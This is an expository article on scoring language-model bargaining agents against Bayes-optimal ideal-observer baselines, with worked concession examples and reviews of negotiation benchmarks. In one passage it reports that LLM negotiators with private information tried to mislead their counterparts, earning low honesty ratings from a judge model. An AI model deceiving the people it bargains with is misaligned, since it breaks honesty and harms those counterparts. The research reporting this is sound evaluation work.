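# Ideal-observer baselines for scoring language-model bargaining concessions

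## Bargaining, concessions and the need for a standard

In a price negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange offers until they agree or one of them gives up. A concession is a move towards the other side: the seller asks for less than before, or the buyer bids more. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now bargain on behalf of people and firms. The systems surveyed in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) include FishBargain, a bargaining agent that its developers tested with real sellers on the marketplace Xianyu. When a model acting as the seller cuts its price, it may be responding sensibly to something the buyer did or giving in to a buyer who merely pushed. An ideal-observer baseline helps distinguish the two by comparing the model's offers with those of a hypothetical negotiator that has the same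 information and makes the best possible use of it.

### Limits, surplus and delay

In the sale of a used bicycle, for example, the seller might refuse any price below 40 and the buyer any price above 70. Economists call each limit a reservation price, the worst price that party would accept. Both sides would accept any price from 40 to 70, and this range is the zone of possible agreement. Its width, 30, is the surplus created by a deal, and the price determines how the two sides split it. At a price of 60, the seller gains 20 and the buyer 10, so the seller's share of the surplus is two thirds. If the buyer could pay only 30, there would be no zone of possible agreement, and the sensible outcome would be no deal.

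Normally neither side knows the other's limit. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, attribute much of the delay and waste in bargaining to this uncertainty, because the parties have to learn about each other before they can find suitable terms, and each has a reason to misstate its position. For example, a buyer who would pay 70 for the bicycle benefits if the seller believes they can't pay that much.

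Bargaining usually runs in rounds. One side names a price, and the other accepts, refuses, makes a counter-offer or leaves. There may be a deadline (Bergemann and colleagues' simulator stops after ten rounds). If the parties don't reach a deal, each keeps what it had, which economists usually count as a gain of 0.

Waiting also reduces the value of a gain, and a discount factor expresses by how much. With a factor of 0.9 per round, a gain of 20 in the second round is worth 18 in the first. This matters in practice. In a study by Backus and others of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, cited by Bergemann and colleagues, the more patient buyers got lower prices.

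A party's successive offers, each no worse for the other side than the last, form its concession path. A seller who asks 60 and then 48 has a path of two steps. A path can be hard to record because a price mentioned in conversation may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so Bergemann and colleagues had their models submit binding offers through a separate command, outside the chat.

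### Beliefs about a hidden limit

A counterpart's type is the set of hidden characteristics that shape how it bargains. In TERMS-Bench, a negotiation benchmark introduced in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a type consists of a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. For the bicycle, two buyer types are enough, one with a limit of 70 and one with a limit of 48. The seller's prior is the probability it gives to each type before the buyer acts, say one half each.

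Now the seller asks 60 and the buyer refuses. A buyer with a limit of 48 will always refuse, but a buyer with a limit of 70 may refuse too. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 12* of a course at MIT that a party can refuse an acceptable offer in the hope that the other side will change its beliefs and offer better terms. Suppose that buyers with the high limit do this half the time. Of 100 buyers, 50 have the low limit and all of them refuse, while 50 have the high limit and 25 of them refuse. So 25 of the 75 refusals come from buyers who can pay 70. After a refusal, the probability that the buyer has the high limit therefore drops from one half to one third, which is called the posterior.

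The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Dilmé (2024), in *Bargaining with Binary Private Information*, uses it in this form for a seller who has just met a refusal:

$$h' = \frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + (1-h)(1-b)}$$

Here *h* is the prior probability of the high limit, *h′* is the posterior, and *a* and *b* are the probabilities that a high-limit and a low-limit buyer accept the offer. For the bicycle, *h* and *a* are both one half and *b* is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation without the formula, as striking out every possibility that the evidence excludes (in the bicycle example, the 25 buyers who would have accepted) and scaling up the rest until the probabilities again sum to one. The rule doesn't supply the prior, and Bayesians disagree about how to choose it.

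A seller can use its beliefs to choose a price by comparing the expected utility of each option, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one round is left, and either kind of buyer will now accept any price within its limit. If the seller holds at 60, it gains 20 with probability one third, or about 6.7 on average. If it cuts to 48, it gains 8 for certain, so it should cut. At the original probability of one half, holding would have gained 10 on average, so the seller should have held. The refusal changes the seller's best choice only because one kind of buyer refuses more often than the other.

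Utility here means money gained, but the two can differ. A seller who urgently needs cash might prefer a guaranteed 8 to a 50% chance of 20.

A policy is a rule that gives the next move for every possible history of the negotiation. "Ask 60, and after a refusal ask 48" is a policy. If waiting costs nothing, it earns 11 on average, because a quarter of buyers pay 60 at once and the rest pay 48. Asking 48 straight away earns 8. But the average of 11 assumes that buyers' habits stay fixed. If buyers expected the cut, they would always refuse 60, and the policy would also earn 8.

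Intuition easily goes wrong in reasoning of this kind. In *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1983) solved a two-player, two-period game in which each player's moves give information to the other. They examined how the chance of a concession or an impasse changes with the cost and length of bargaining and the size of the zone of agreement. Many of the results surprised them, and they advised readers to distrust common perceptions about such effects and check them in the particular game.

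### What the raw measures miss

Many tests of negotiating models report the deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. An agent can get close to the maximum rate just by conceding. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language models and three mechanical rules against the same simulated counterparts. One rule gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its own reservation price with every offer, whatever the counterpart did. It closed 99.9% of the possible deals and took about 39% of the surplus. The language models that closed at least 97% took 52% to 69% on average. So agents with similar deal rates can earn very different amounts. A higher deal rate is also not always better, because every agreement was a failure in the episodes where no price suited both sides.

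A missed deal doesn't prove that the seller bargained badly either. If the bicycle seller has good reason to think there is a three-in-four chance that the buyer's limit is high, holding at 60 in the last round is worth 15 on average, while the price cut is worth 8. Holding is the better choice, even though it loses the sale one time in four.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the parties can't be sure a zone of agreement exists, no voluntary and unsubsidised set of bargaining rules produces every worthwhile deal. The proof assumes that the parties are risk-neutral and that their limits are independent of each other. Ausubel and colleagues work out the case in which each limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Even the best rules then produce a trade only when the surplus is larger than a quarter, and they realise 84% of the possible gains. A benchmark that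 treated a deal rate of 100% as the ideal would set a target that strategic bargainers can't reach under those conditions.

Average price is worse because it rises when richer buyers happen to appear and leaves out sales that fell through. Surplus share corrects for the buyers' wealth, provided the evaluator knows both sides' limits, as it does in a simulator. But it still depends heavily on the other negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models. In the deals it closed as a seller, OpenAI's o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and 67.7% against another copy of itself.

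Bergemann and colleagues define a seller's concession rate as the part of its remaining margin that it gives up in one round. A bicycle seller with a limit of 40 who goes from 60 to 48 gives up 12 out of 20, a rate of 0.6. In their results, models that conceded faster did not always earn less. There is some sign of that pattern among buyers, where Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest, at 0.67, and took the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3%. The results for sellers are mixed. Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded slowly, at 0.43, and took the second-largest share, 72.6%, but o3 took the largest share with the highest concession rate of the five models, 0.55. o3 also took the largest share as a buyer, this time with the lowest rate, 0.47.

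o3's opening offers probably account for much of its success as a fast-conceding seller. It began at about three times its reservation price, where the others began at about twice theirs, so it could concede quickly and still finish high. The evidence is thin on causes, since it comes from five models of 2025, all working from a prompt that included the same bargaining advice. It is enough to rule out concession speed as a score.

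A larger tournament would not fix the measure, because the problem arises even in a single price cut. In the earlier example, the seller asked 60, met a refusal and came down to 48. If the buyer's limit was 48, the cut raised the seller's gain from 0 to 8. If the buyer was bluffing and could pay 70, the cut lost the seller 12. The two transcripts can match word for word, with the same deal rate, price, and size and speed of concession.

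Surplus share does differ between the two cases, but only because of luck. The seller makes the same decision on the same information, yet gets 100% of the surplus from the poorer buyer and 27% from the bluffer.

A fair grade has to depend on what the seller could know. With a posterior probability of one third that the buyer had a high limit, the cut was right whichever buyer was there, and selling to a bluffer at 48 was bad luck. But if high-limit buyers refuse a price of 60 nine times out of ten, a refusal is only weak evidence of a low limit. The posterior is then 0.47, holding is worth about 9.5, and the same cut from 60 to 48 is a mistake, even when it rescues a sale. The cut is the same size in both cases, so size alone can't be used to grade it. A grader can instead compare the seller's move with that of an ideal observer, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the best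 move under stated assumptions.

### The two-buyer example

Economists often study this problem with one seller, who makes all the offers, and one buyer, who has one of two possible limits. Only the seller makes offers because an offer from a party with private information is also a signal about that information, and Wolitzky notes that games with such signals have so many equilibria that clean results are hard to get. Dilmé describes the use of two limits as the smallest departure from a world in which the seller knows everything, and one that often allows exact solutions. In his model, the buyer and the seller may discount the future at different rates, and the bargaining may have a deadline or go on indefinitely.

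A version with round numbers has these rules:

- The agent sells one item, which is worth 0 to it.
- The buyer's limit is 100 with probability *h* and 60 otherwise. The agent knows *h* but not the limit.
- There are two rounds. In each, the agent names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses twice, there is no deal and both sides gain nothing.
- Money received in the second round is worth 0.9 of its face value.
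- A buyer who gains exactly nothing from an offer accepts it.

If *h* is 0.3, 30 buyers in 100 can pay up to 100 and the other 70 can pay up to 60. A sale at 60 is worth 60 to the agent in the first round and 54 in the second. The rule about a buyer who gains nothing only breaks ties, so that the agent can sell at exactly 60 to a buyer with that limit instead of at 59.99. Every price between 0 and 60 suits both parties whichever type the buyer is, so a zone of possible agreement always exists. The agent is unsure only whether that zone ends at 60 or at 100.

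The rules don't specify how a buyer with a limit of 100 behaves in the first round. If such a buyer accepts any price up to 100, a refusal of 90 proves that the limit is 60. But the buyer might refuse 90 and wait for a lower price, depending on how much it minds the delay, and then a refusal is much weaker evidence of a limit of 60. An assumption about this behavior is a counterpart model, and the agent's best prices depend on it as well as on *h*.

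## What an ideal observer is in a negotiation

The idea of an ideal observer comes from vision research. *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research* (Geisler, 2010) defines it as a hypothetical device that does a perceptual task as well as the available information allows. Even an ideal observer will miss some faint flashes of light, because photons arrive at random and a faint flash sometimes delivers no more of them than the dark background does. If a person misses more flashes than the ideal observer would, the extra errors come from the eye or the brain.

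Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, illustrate the method with a lamp that a switch sets to high or low. The observer gets one noisy reading of the brightness and has to guess the setting. The ideal observer uses Bayes' rule to calculate which setting is more probable and picks that one, so if "high" is more common, it will guess "high" at a dimmer reading than it would if both settings were equally common. Kersten and Mamassian define a real observer's efficiency as the number of samples the ideal observer would need divided by the number the real observer needs for the same performance, so an observer with an efficiency of one half needs twice as many samples as the ideal.

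The modern form of ideal-observer theory is credited to work on signal detection in the 1950s. In *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, Geisler (1989) traces the theory's first use in vision to de Vries and Rose in the early 1940s. They calculated that an ideal observer's threshold for detecting a spot of light grows with the square root of the background's brightness, so a background four times as bright doubles the threshold.

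The observer's guess doesn't change the lamp, but a seller's price either ends the negotiation or draws a response, and it also affects how much the response reveals. In the two-buyer example, the buyer's limit is 100 with probability 0.3 and 60 otherwise. If buyers accept any price within their limit, the agent learns nothing by asking 60, because everyone accepts. If it asks 100, a refusal proves that the limit is 60, but the sale then comes a round later and is worth 54. The agent has to weigh what it might learn against the cost of the delay.

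Vision is partly similar to negotiation, since where people look affects what they see next. *Object Learning Improves Feature Extraction but Does Not Improve Feature Selection* used an ideal observer with a limited field of view to measure the information available at each point where people looked. But looking at a picture doesn't change it, whereas a buyer may refuse 100 because it expects 60 to follow.

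### The five ingredients

For perception, Geisler, Burge and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance*, write the best response to input data *z* as

$$r_{opt}(z) = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{\omega} u(r,\omega)\,p(\omega \mid z)$$

Here *ω* is a possible state of the world, *p*(*ω* | *z*) is its probability given the data, and *u*(*r*, *ω*) is the utility of response *r* in that state. A negotiator needs a whole policy, because each offer affects the ones after it. The formula becomes

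$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{t} \mu(t)\,E[u \mid \pi, t]$$

where *t* is a type of counterpart, *μ*(*t*) is its prior probability, and the last term is the average utility that policy *π* earns against that type. To compute the best policy *π*\*, an evaluator has to specify five things:

- the information the agent has, such as its own limit and the offers and messages so far (the set Π contains only policies that use nothing else);
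- the prior over the counterpart's types;
- the counterpart model, which gives each type's response to every offer;
- the utility function, including how much the agent values money that arrives later;
- the protocol, which fixes who can do what and when, and its horizon, the number of rounds.

The best policy under the second formula acts on the posterior at every point it can reach, even though Bayes' rule doesn't appear in the formula. Zhang and colleagues similarly call the reference policy in TERMS-Bench optimal only for a stated prior, counterpart model, protocol, horizon and utility function.

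In the two-buyer example, if buyers accept any price within their limit, the best policy is to ask 100 first and then 60 if the buyer refuses. This earns 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 54 = 67.8 on average, compared with 60 for asking 60 from the start. The table varies one part of this setup at a time.

| Change | Ideal observer's prices | Its average earnings | Earnings if the agent asks 100 first |
|---|---|---|---|
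| None | 100, then 60 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Information: the agent sees the buyer's limit | The buyer's limit, at once | 72 | 67.8 |
| Prior: only one buyer in ten can pay 100 | 60 at once | 60 | 58.6 |
| Counterpart model: high-limit buyers refuse any first price above 60 | 60 at once | 60 | 54 |
| Utility: second-round money is worth 0.7 of its face value | 60 at once | 60 | 59.4 |
| Protocol: there is only one round | 60 | 60 | 30 |

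A model that opens at 60 falls 7.8 short of optimal play under the original assumptions, but the same opening is optimal under the changed prior, counterpart model, utility or protocol. So the claim that a model conceded too early means little until the evaluator states all five ingredients. The formula also holds the counterpart's habits fixed, whereas an equilibrium standard assumes the counterpart responds optimally to the agent.

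### Hindsight, equal splits, people and fixed rules

An evaluator who knows the buyer's limit could compare each deal with the most the seller could have got. In the two-buyer example, that maximum averages 72 and the ideal observer averages 67.8. Hindsight grading would mark even the ideal observer down by 4.2 per negotiation, which is what it loses by using a round to find out which buyers can't pay 100. No seller could avoid that loss without seeing the limit. Surplus share has the same flaw of penalizing sellers for not knowing the limit.

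The Nash bargaining solution divides a surplus by picking the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If both sides get nothing without a deal and each values every extra dollar equally, that price lies midway between their limits, which are the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, compared five language models with this midpoint as they haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The same model played both buyer and seller. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time and sent a message, and they traded once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. A deal was always possible. The researchers varied which side knew the other's limit, and a side that didn't know it got only a range, such as $1.20 to $2.10 for the rice seller.

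When both sides knew both limits, every model's average price was within 7% of the surplus from the midpoint. When only the seller knew both, the price fell below the midpoint, by 8% of the surplus for Qwen3.5-9B and by 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, although theory predicts that the seller takes most of the surplus. When only the buyer knew both, the price rose above the midpoint by 13% to 18%. The better-informed side got the smaller share of the surplus in both cases, apparently because it conceded towards the other side's extreme opening prices. This happened even though the informed side tried to mislead the other. A judge model rated its honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0, for outright lies, to 4.

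This is good evidence that the models waste information, but the midpoint can't show how much of the concession was a mistake. The midpoint depends on both limits, which an uninformed side can't know. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also computed an expected midpoint from each side's beliefs, which changed the average deviations by no more than 3 percentage points. Both versions ignore how the buyer would respond to a higher price. In the two-buyer example, the average limit is 72, so the expected equal split is a price of 36. A seller who asked for that price would earn 36, about half of what the ideal observer earns.

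Their training experiments also cast doubt on the midpoint as a guide to what a seller could get from the buyer they used. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit as a seller against a fixed buyer whose limit it knew. With one of the two training methods, the average closing price was slightly above the buyer's limit after training. The deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, but the seller's average profit rose by 18% of the surplus.

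Other researchers use human play as the standard. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people who had bargained over the same house. The buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. The median human deal was $230,000, halfway between those limits. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times. When the models bargained in natural language, the median deal was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

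Shah and colleagues attribute these results to poor strategy, but a price of $225,000 gives the buyer the entire surplus and the seller none. Since one model played both roles, its distance from the human midpoint combines the buyer's best possible result with the seller's worst. An ideal observer would score each role separately.

They also measured the shape of the concessions. They fitted an S-shaped curve, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), to each side's offers *y* over the turns *x*, and defined a concession-rigidity index:

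$$CRI = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

*T* is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|*a*| is the length of the stretch when offers move fastest. The index is near 1 when a party concedes in a short burst and near 0 when it concedes steadily. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly more rigid than people.

I would not lean on these numbers.

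Elsewhere, the paper describes the index as the share of turns in which a party repeats its offer or refuses to move, which is a different quantity. The curve also has four parameters, but the negotiations lasted only five or six turns on average. Even a reliable index would measure only how closely a model resembles people, who may split the difference out of habit or a sense of fairness.

Fixed-percentage rules are a simpler baseline. Besides the 30% rule, Zhang and colleagues tested 1% and 10% versions. The 1% rule took 27% of the surplus and the 10% rule took 29%, while GPT-4o-mini took 19%. A model that does worse than a rule that doesn't respond to the other side's behavior is clearly bargaining badly, but doing better than the rule is little evidence that it bargains well.

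A fixed rule can match the ideal observer by accident. In the two-buyer example, a seller that opens at 100 and concedes 40% of the distance to its limit of 0 will ask 100 and then 60, just as the ideal observer does. If only one buyer in ten can pay 100, the ideal observer opens at 60, but the rule still opens at 100.

### Equal information

For a fair comparison, the ideal observer should have only the information the agent has. In TERMS-Bench, the simulated counterpart chooses its move, then draws a hidden sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a hidden posture (concede, hold or pressure). A language model then writes a message to match them. The agent sees the price and the message, but not the sentiment or posture.

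Zhang and colleagues call their reference policy "Oracle-Cue". A reference that receives the cues directly is an upper bound. The agent has to infer the cues from prose, and different cues may produce similar wording, so some of the information may never reach it. The agent can therefore fall short of the reference without making a mistake. Kersten and Mamassian describe a similar mismatch in vision, where a modeller may give the ideal observer geometrical features directly, while a person has to work them out from patterns of light.

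Geisler locates this kind of loss by comparing the ideal observer's performance before and after a stage of the visual system, such as the optics of the eye. The drop in performance measures the information lost at that stage. An evaluator of negotiations could likewise compute one ideal observer that sees the cues and another that sees only the text. The gap between the two would measure the loss due to the wording, and the agent would be penalized only for falling short of the observer that sees only the text.

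The text-only observer is hard to build because it requires the probability of every possible message from each type of counterpart. Removing the information from the text is easier. Shah and colleagues ran a version of the house sale with numerical offers only, and two of the six counterpart families in TERMS-Bench have cues that reveal nothing about the type.

The ideal observer's prior is also information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues put the range of the other side's limit in the prompt, so an ideal observer that starts from that range has no advantage over the language model. It would have one if the prompt left the range out.

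### If nobody is ideal

This standard is useful even though no real negotiator reaches it. Geisler suggests that ideal-observer theory got little attention in vision research partly because it predicted human performance badly, but he doesn't accept that as a reason to dismiss it. The theory describes the physical limits on performance, so a poor fit shows that later stages of visual processing lose a lot of information. In a negotiation, a large gap means that the negotiator could have earned more by using the same evidence better, provided the assumptions hold.

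*Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye* likens the ideal observer to a standard of omniscience. This comparison better fits grading in hindsight, since an ideal observer knows only what the agent could know. The paper also casts doubt on whether researchers can describe an environment objectively, which is a more serious problem for bargaining. Physicists can measure the light that enters an eye, but an evaluator usually has to choose the prior and the counterpart model, and a bad choice can by itself create a gap between the agent and the ideal observer.

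Even when the ideal observer's assumptions are sound, a gap between it and the model doesn't show that the model is at fault. *The Bayesian boom* advises researchers who see surprising behaviour to check whether the participant understood the task differently. Shah and colleagues also ran six scenarios in which they varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. The buyer prompts they published for these scenarios set a target of $225,000, which is the seller's limit. When the prompts left out the details of the house, GPT-4.1-mini's median deal was exactly $225,000 in all six scenarios, so the buyer may just have been following its instructions.

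In the rice scenario of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the prompt describes a seller who wants competitive prices and "a modest profit", but the score counts only money. A seller that conceded most of its margin would score well below a profit-maximising ideal observer, even though it had done what the prompt asked.

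## Computing the Bayes-optimal concession path

The ideal observer follows the policy that earns the most on average, but there are too many policies to try them all. A seller with 50 possible prices and ten rounds already has about 10<sup>17</sup> lists of prices to compare. The practical method starts from the last round, where the agent doesn't have to think ahead, and works back to the opening offer.

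### One offer left

In the last round, a refusal ends the negotiation, so the agent only has to weigh the price against the chance of a sale. If the agent is a seller with a limit of *c*, and *L* is the buyer's unknown limit, the best price *p* maximises

$$(p-c)\,P(L \ge p)$$

When the item is worth nothing to the seller, this is just the price times the probability that the buyer accepts it.

Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, give the example of a house sale. The seller would go as low as $250,000 and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000. The best single price is $275,000. One buyer in four would pay it, so the average gain is a quarter of $25,000, or $6,250. More buyers would accept $270,000, but the average gain would fall to $6,000, as it would at $280,000. When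 the buyer's limit is evenly spread over a range, the best price is halfway between the seller's limit and the most any buyer would pay, unless even the lowest limit a buyer could have is above that midpoint.

In the two-buyer example, the buyer's limit is either 100 or 60, and only those two prices are worth considering, because a price of 80, for example, sells to the same buyers as 100 but brings in less. With one offer left, asking 60 earns 60 for certain, and asking 100 earns 100*h* on average, where *h* is the probability that the buyer's limit is 100. The agent should therefore ask 100 only if *h* is above 0.6.

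### Several offers

Now suppose there are two rounds, and the buyer accepts any price within its limit instead of waiting for a lower one. The agent can solve this by backward induction. It works out the best second-round price for each belief it might hold after the first round, then uses these prices and their expected payoffs to choose the first price.

After a refusal of 100, the best second price is 60, which is worth 54 because of the delay. On average, opening at 100 earns

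$$100h + 54(1-h) = 54 + 46h$$

When *h* is 0.5, this comes to 77, while asking for 60 immediately yields 60. Opening above 100 wastes a round, since every buyer refuses and the agent learns nothing.

Opening at 100 is better whenever *h* is above 6/46, or about 0.13. Compared with selling at 60 straight away, opening at 100 gains 40 if the buyer can pay 100 and loses 6 otherwise. The last-round threshold is much higher, at 0.6, because a refusal then loses the whole 60.

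The solution also determines how much to concede. After a refusal of 100, the agent has to drop to 60, because no remaining buyer will pay even 61. If a seller goes from 100 to 90, its second offer can't succeed, and when *h* is 0.5 it earns 50 on average instead of 77.

The path has a single large drop because there are only two possible limits. With a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent does better to come down in stages. Let it make *n* offers, at prices *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on down to *p*<sub>n</sub>, and suppose that delay costs nothing. Each price sells to the buyers who can afford it but couldn't afford the one before. The average earnings are

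$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(p_{i-1}-p_i), \qquad p_0 = 1$$

At the maximum, a small change in any one price makes no difference to *R*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p_{i-1} - 2p_i + p_{i+1} = 0, \qquad p_{n+1} = 0$$

So every price is the midpoint of its two neighbours, which means that the prices are equally spaced:

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{i}{n+1}$$

A seller with one offer asks a price of 1/2. With two offers it asks 2/3 and then 1/3, and with nine it goes from 0.9 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. Average earnings with *n* offers are *n*/(2(*n* + 1)), which is 1/4 for one offer and 1/3 for two. As *n* grows, they approach 1/2, the buyers' average limit. Even a seller who could see each buyer's limit would earn no more than that on average.

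Backward induction gives the same answer. After a buyer refuses *p*<sub>1</sub>, the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *p*<sub>1</sub>, so the best last price is half of *p*<sub>1</sub>. The seller's expected revenue is then *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>1</sub>²/4, which is highest when *p*<sub>1</sub> is 2/3.

When the agent lowers its price in equal steps, each step gives up a larger share of its remaining margin. On the path with nine offers, the share is 11% when the price goes from 0.9 to 0.8 and 50% when it goes from 0.2 to 0.1, so no rule that concedes a fixed percentage can follow this path. Discounting later rounds lowers the best prices. If second-round money is worth 0.9 of its face value, the best two prices are about 0.65 and 0.32.

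The agent can work out its whole concession path here before the negotiation starts, even though it learns something from every refusal. It makes another offer only if the counterpart has refused all the earlier ones, so it knows in advance what it will have learned by each round. If the counterpart also makes offers, many different histories can occur, and the agent needs a policy that covers all of them.

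### Earlier work on conceding and accepting

Researchers in automated negotiation solved parts of this problem before language models could bargain. Many of their programs conceded according to a formula based on the time left. A "Boulware" program holds out until shortly before the deadline, while a "Conceder" gives ground early. Baarslag and several co-authors looked for optimal formulas, objecting that developers chose the existing ones more or less arbitrarily.

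Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, studied when to accept. They treated the counterpart's offers as random draws. The agent sees one offer per round, can't return to an offer it has refused, and gets nothing if it refuses them all. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the agent. If *j* more offers are still to come, it should accept the current one when it is worth at least *v*<sub>j</sub>, where

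$$v_0 = 0, \qquad v_j = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}v_{j-1}^2$$

With one more offer to come, waiting is worth 0.5 on average. With two to come, it is worth 0.625, because half the time the next offer is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and otherwise the agent waits for the last one. With ten to come, the agent should reject any offer below 0.86.

In simulations against a program that proposed random divisions of a pie, this rule won 86% of the pie in ten rounds and 98% in a hundred, as the theory predicts. It beat every agent from the 2010 and 2011 Automated Negotiating Agents Competitions, a yearly contest for negotiating programs. Its advantage over a simpler rule, which accepts anything above a fixed, well-chosen level, was largest in short negotiations. Over two rounds, the simpler rule averages 0.593 and the optimal rule 0.625. Over a hundred rounds, the averages are 0.969 and 0.981.

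Most counterparts concede over time, so the agent has to forecast their offers. Baarslag and Hindriks fitted a statistical model to the offers received so far. When their agent used the forecasts without adjustment, it overestimated what the counterpart would offer and held out too long. A cruder version, which treated every value from zero up to a high estimate as equally likely, outscored all the competition agents.

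Baarslag and colleagues then considered what a seller should offer a buyer who accepts any price within its limit. Their seller ignores counter-offers and keeps the same estimate of the buyer's limit after every refusal. Its best prices equal the acceptance thresholds, 0.5 with one offer left and 0.625 with two. In the house example, if the buyer's limit is now between $250,000 and $300,000, the seller asks $281,250 and then $275,000.

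This path differs from 2/3 and 1/3 because the seller doesn't learn from the refusal. A buyer who refuses 0.625 has a limit below 0.625, and four in five of those buyers will also refuse 0.5. The prices would be right for a buyer who drew a new limit before each offer. The table compares the two paths when the buyer's limit stays the same. The last column shows what the seller who doesn't learn would expect to earn.

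| Offers | Equally spaced prices | Average earnings | Prices without learning | Average earnings | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.625, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.70, 0.625, 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.91 down to 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.86 down to 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.74 |

With ten offers, the seller expects to earn 0.74 on average from buyers who can pay only 0.5 on average. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that their seller overestimates its earnings because it can't infer from refusals that the buyer can't pay high prices.

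In their simulations, the path still earned more than three leading competition agents and the standard time-based formulas at every negotiation length they tried, from 1 to 100 rounds. Its lead was clearest with a single round, where many of the other programs demanded too much and failed to reach a deal. But they didn't test it against the equally spaced path, so their results show only that it beat the rules of thumb then in use.

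A third paper, *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* by Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, covers agreements on several issues, such as price and delivery time, and negotiations in which each extra offer carries a penalty. It starts from a list of *n* possible deals. The agent assigns each deal an independent probability of acceptance and must decide how many to propose, which ones, and in what order.

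The agent should propose the deals from best to worst for itself, whatever their chances of acceptance. Take two deals worth *u* and *v* to the agent, with *u* larger, which the counterpart would accept with probabilities *p* and *q*. Proposing the better deal first has expected value *pu* + (1 − *p*)*qv*, and proposing it second has expected value *qv* + (1 − *q*)*pu*. The difference is *pq*(*u* − *v*), which is positive if both deals have some chance of acceptance. The order matters only when the counterpart would accept either deal, because the agent then gets whichever it proposes first.

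Baarslag and colleagues' Greedy Concession Algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the deal that raises the expected payoff most. It stops when the next deal would add less than the penalty for making another offer, then sorts the list from best to worst. Its running time grows as *O*(*n*² log *n*), where *n* is the number of deals, whereas checking every possible sequence would take factorial time. They prove that the result is optimal if the penalty for each extra offer is at least as large as the one before. A deadline fits this condition because the penalty is zero up to the deadline and infinite after it.

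This short-sighted procedure finds the best list. In the proof, the agent sends all its offers at once, the counterpart marks the ones it would accept, and the agent takes the best of those. This reduces the problem to choosing a set of offers. Earlier work in economics had shown that greedy selection solves that problem.

The researchers tested the algorithm in four scenarios with between 27 and 1,600 possible deals. With a deadline of 15 rounds, it averaged 0.95 in the largest scenario, while the four rival programs averaged from 0.85 to 0.89. In the smallest, it averaged 0.88, and one rival did equally well. The researchers expected the algorithm to win because it was given the probability that the simulated counterpart would accept each deal, which the rivals didn't use. The comparison mainly shows how much that information helps when there are too many deals to try them all.

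Independent probabilities fit a price negotiation poorly because a buyer who refuses 60 will also refuse 70. When the buyer has a single fixed limit, greedy selection can miss the best list of prices. If that limit is spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy selection picks 0.5 first, then adds either 0.75 or 0.25. Either pair earns 0.3125 on average, while 2/3 and 1/3 earn 0.333.

But Baarslag and colleagues also advise the agent to update its probabilities and plan again before every offer, which recovers nearly all of the loss. A seller that opens at 0.625, takes the refusal into account and then asks half as much earns 0.332, so nearly all of the loss in the two-offer case comes from asking too much in the final offer.

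### The general case

In most negotiations, the counterpart also makes offers, and its behaviour depends on more than its limit. The agent has to choose between accepting, leaving and making another offer, so when to accept and what to offer are a single problem. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions in which some of the facts that determine what happens next are hidden from the decision-maker. Here, the counterpart's type is hidden.

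The agent can't see the type, but it can keep a probability for each possible one. This set of probabilities is its belief state, *b*. After the agent makes a move *x* and sees a response *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

$$b_{x,o}(t) = \frac{b(t)\,P(o \mid t, x)}{\sum_{t'} b(t')\,P(o \mid t', x)}$$

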